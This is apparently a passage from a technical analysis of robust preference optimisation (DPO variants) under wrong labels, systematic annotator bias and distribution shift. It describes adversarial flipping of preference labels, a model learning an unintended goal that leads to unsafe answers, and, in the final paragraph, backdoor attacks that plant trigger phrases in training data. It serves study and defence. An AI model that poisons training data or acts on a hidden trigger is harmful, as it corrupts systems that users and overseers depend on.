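The extra weight e^{m/τ} can be large. When β and τ are both 0.01, as in one of the 8-billion-parameter runs, it equals the factor by which training has raised the odds of the better answer over the worse one. If this factor is 20 and 5% of the labels are wrong, the wrong labels carry 51% of the weight and cancel the pull of the correct ones, so the model stops improving on these comparisons. As the model learns a preference better, errors about it get more weight. Weighting whole groups dilutes scattered errors, but a group with careless annotators still gets too much influence.

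Jian and Yang tested the effect of wrong labels by reversing some of the training choices and keeping the test choices clean. All methods lost accuracy as the share of reversed choices rose. When the reversals were random, rDPO did best; it corrects for a known rate of random errors. When an attacker reversed the comparisons with the clearest preferences, TPO did best at high rates of reversal. Its penalty limits large margins without giving extra weight to the reversed pairs.

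Some errors are systematic. If annotators consistently prefer confident answers to correct ones, the source's p(Y|X) is wrong for the intended purpose, so the ball is centred on the wrong distribution. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey, lists systematically wrong labels among the limitations of robust DPO. A larger radius might include the intended preferences, but we could not tell from the records in which direction they lie.

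### New tasks and other safety problems

A model trained on preferences between chat answers may later have to run software or manage accounts. If the source data has no comparisons from such tasks, the joint KL divergence is infinite and no mixture of the groups includes them. A limit on how far p(Y|X) may change at each x still formally applies, but it would be centred on the model's extrapolation of what people prefer in those tasks.

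Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, match types of distribution shift to safety problems. Of these problems, unfair performance across groups suits the mixture assumption best, because in their definition the proportions of the groups change while p(Y|X) stays fixed. They note that even with methods such as group DRO, accuracy in the worst-off group often remains below the average.

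A model may also rely on a feature that only happens to go with the right answer. Liu and colleagues give the example that a language model trained mainly on multiple-choice safety questions may associate safety with a style of answer and then respond unsafely to open questions. They classify this as a failure of inner alignment, meaning that the model has learned a different goal from the one its training objective specifies. Reweighting can help if the data include some cases where the safe answer doesn't have the usual style, but it can't add open questions to data that are all multiple choice.

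Backdoor attacks are a harder case. An attacker plants a trigger, such as an odd phrase, in training examples that all have the same label. The other labels then have probability zero whenever the trigger is present, so no KL ball of finite radius and no mixture of the records includes the correct behaviour. The same is true when the target contains a class that the source lacks, such as monkeys for a classifier trained on cats and dogs. There, Liu and colleagues recommend measuring the model's uncertainty to flag unfamiliar inputs instead of forcing them into a known class.
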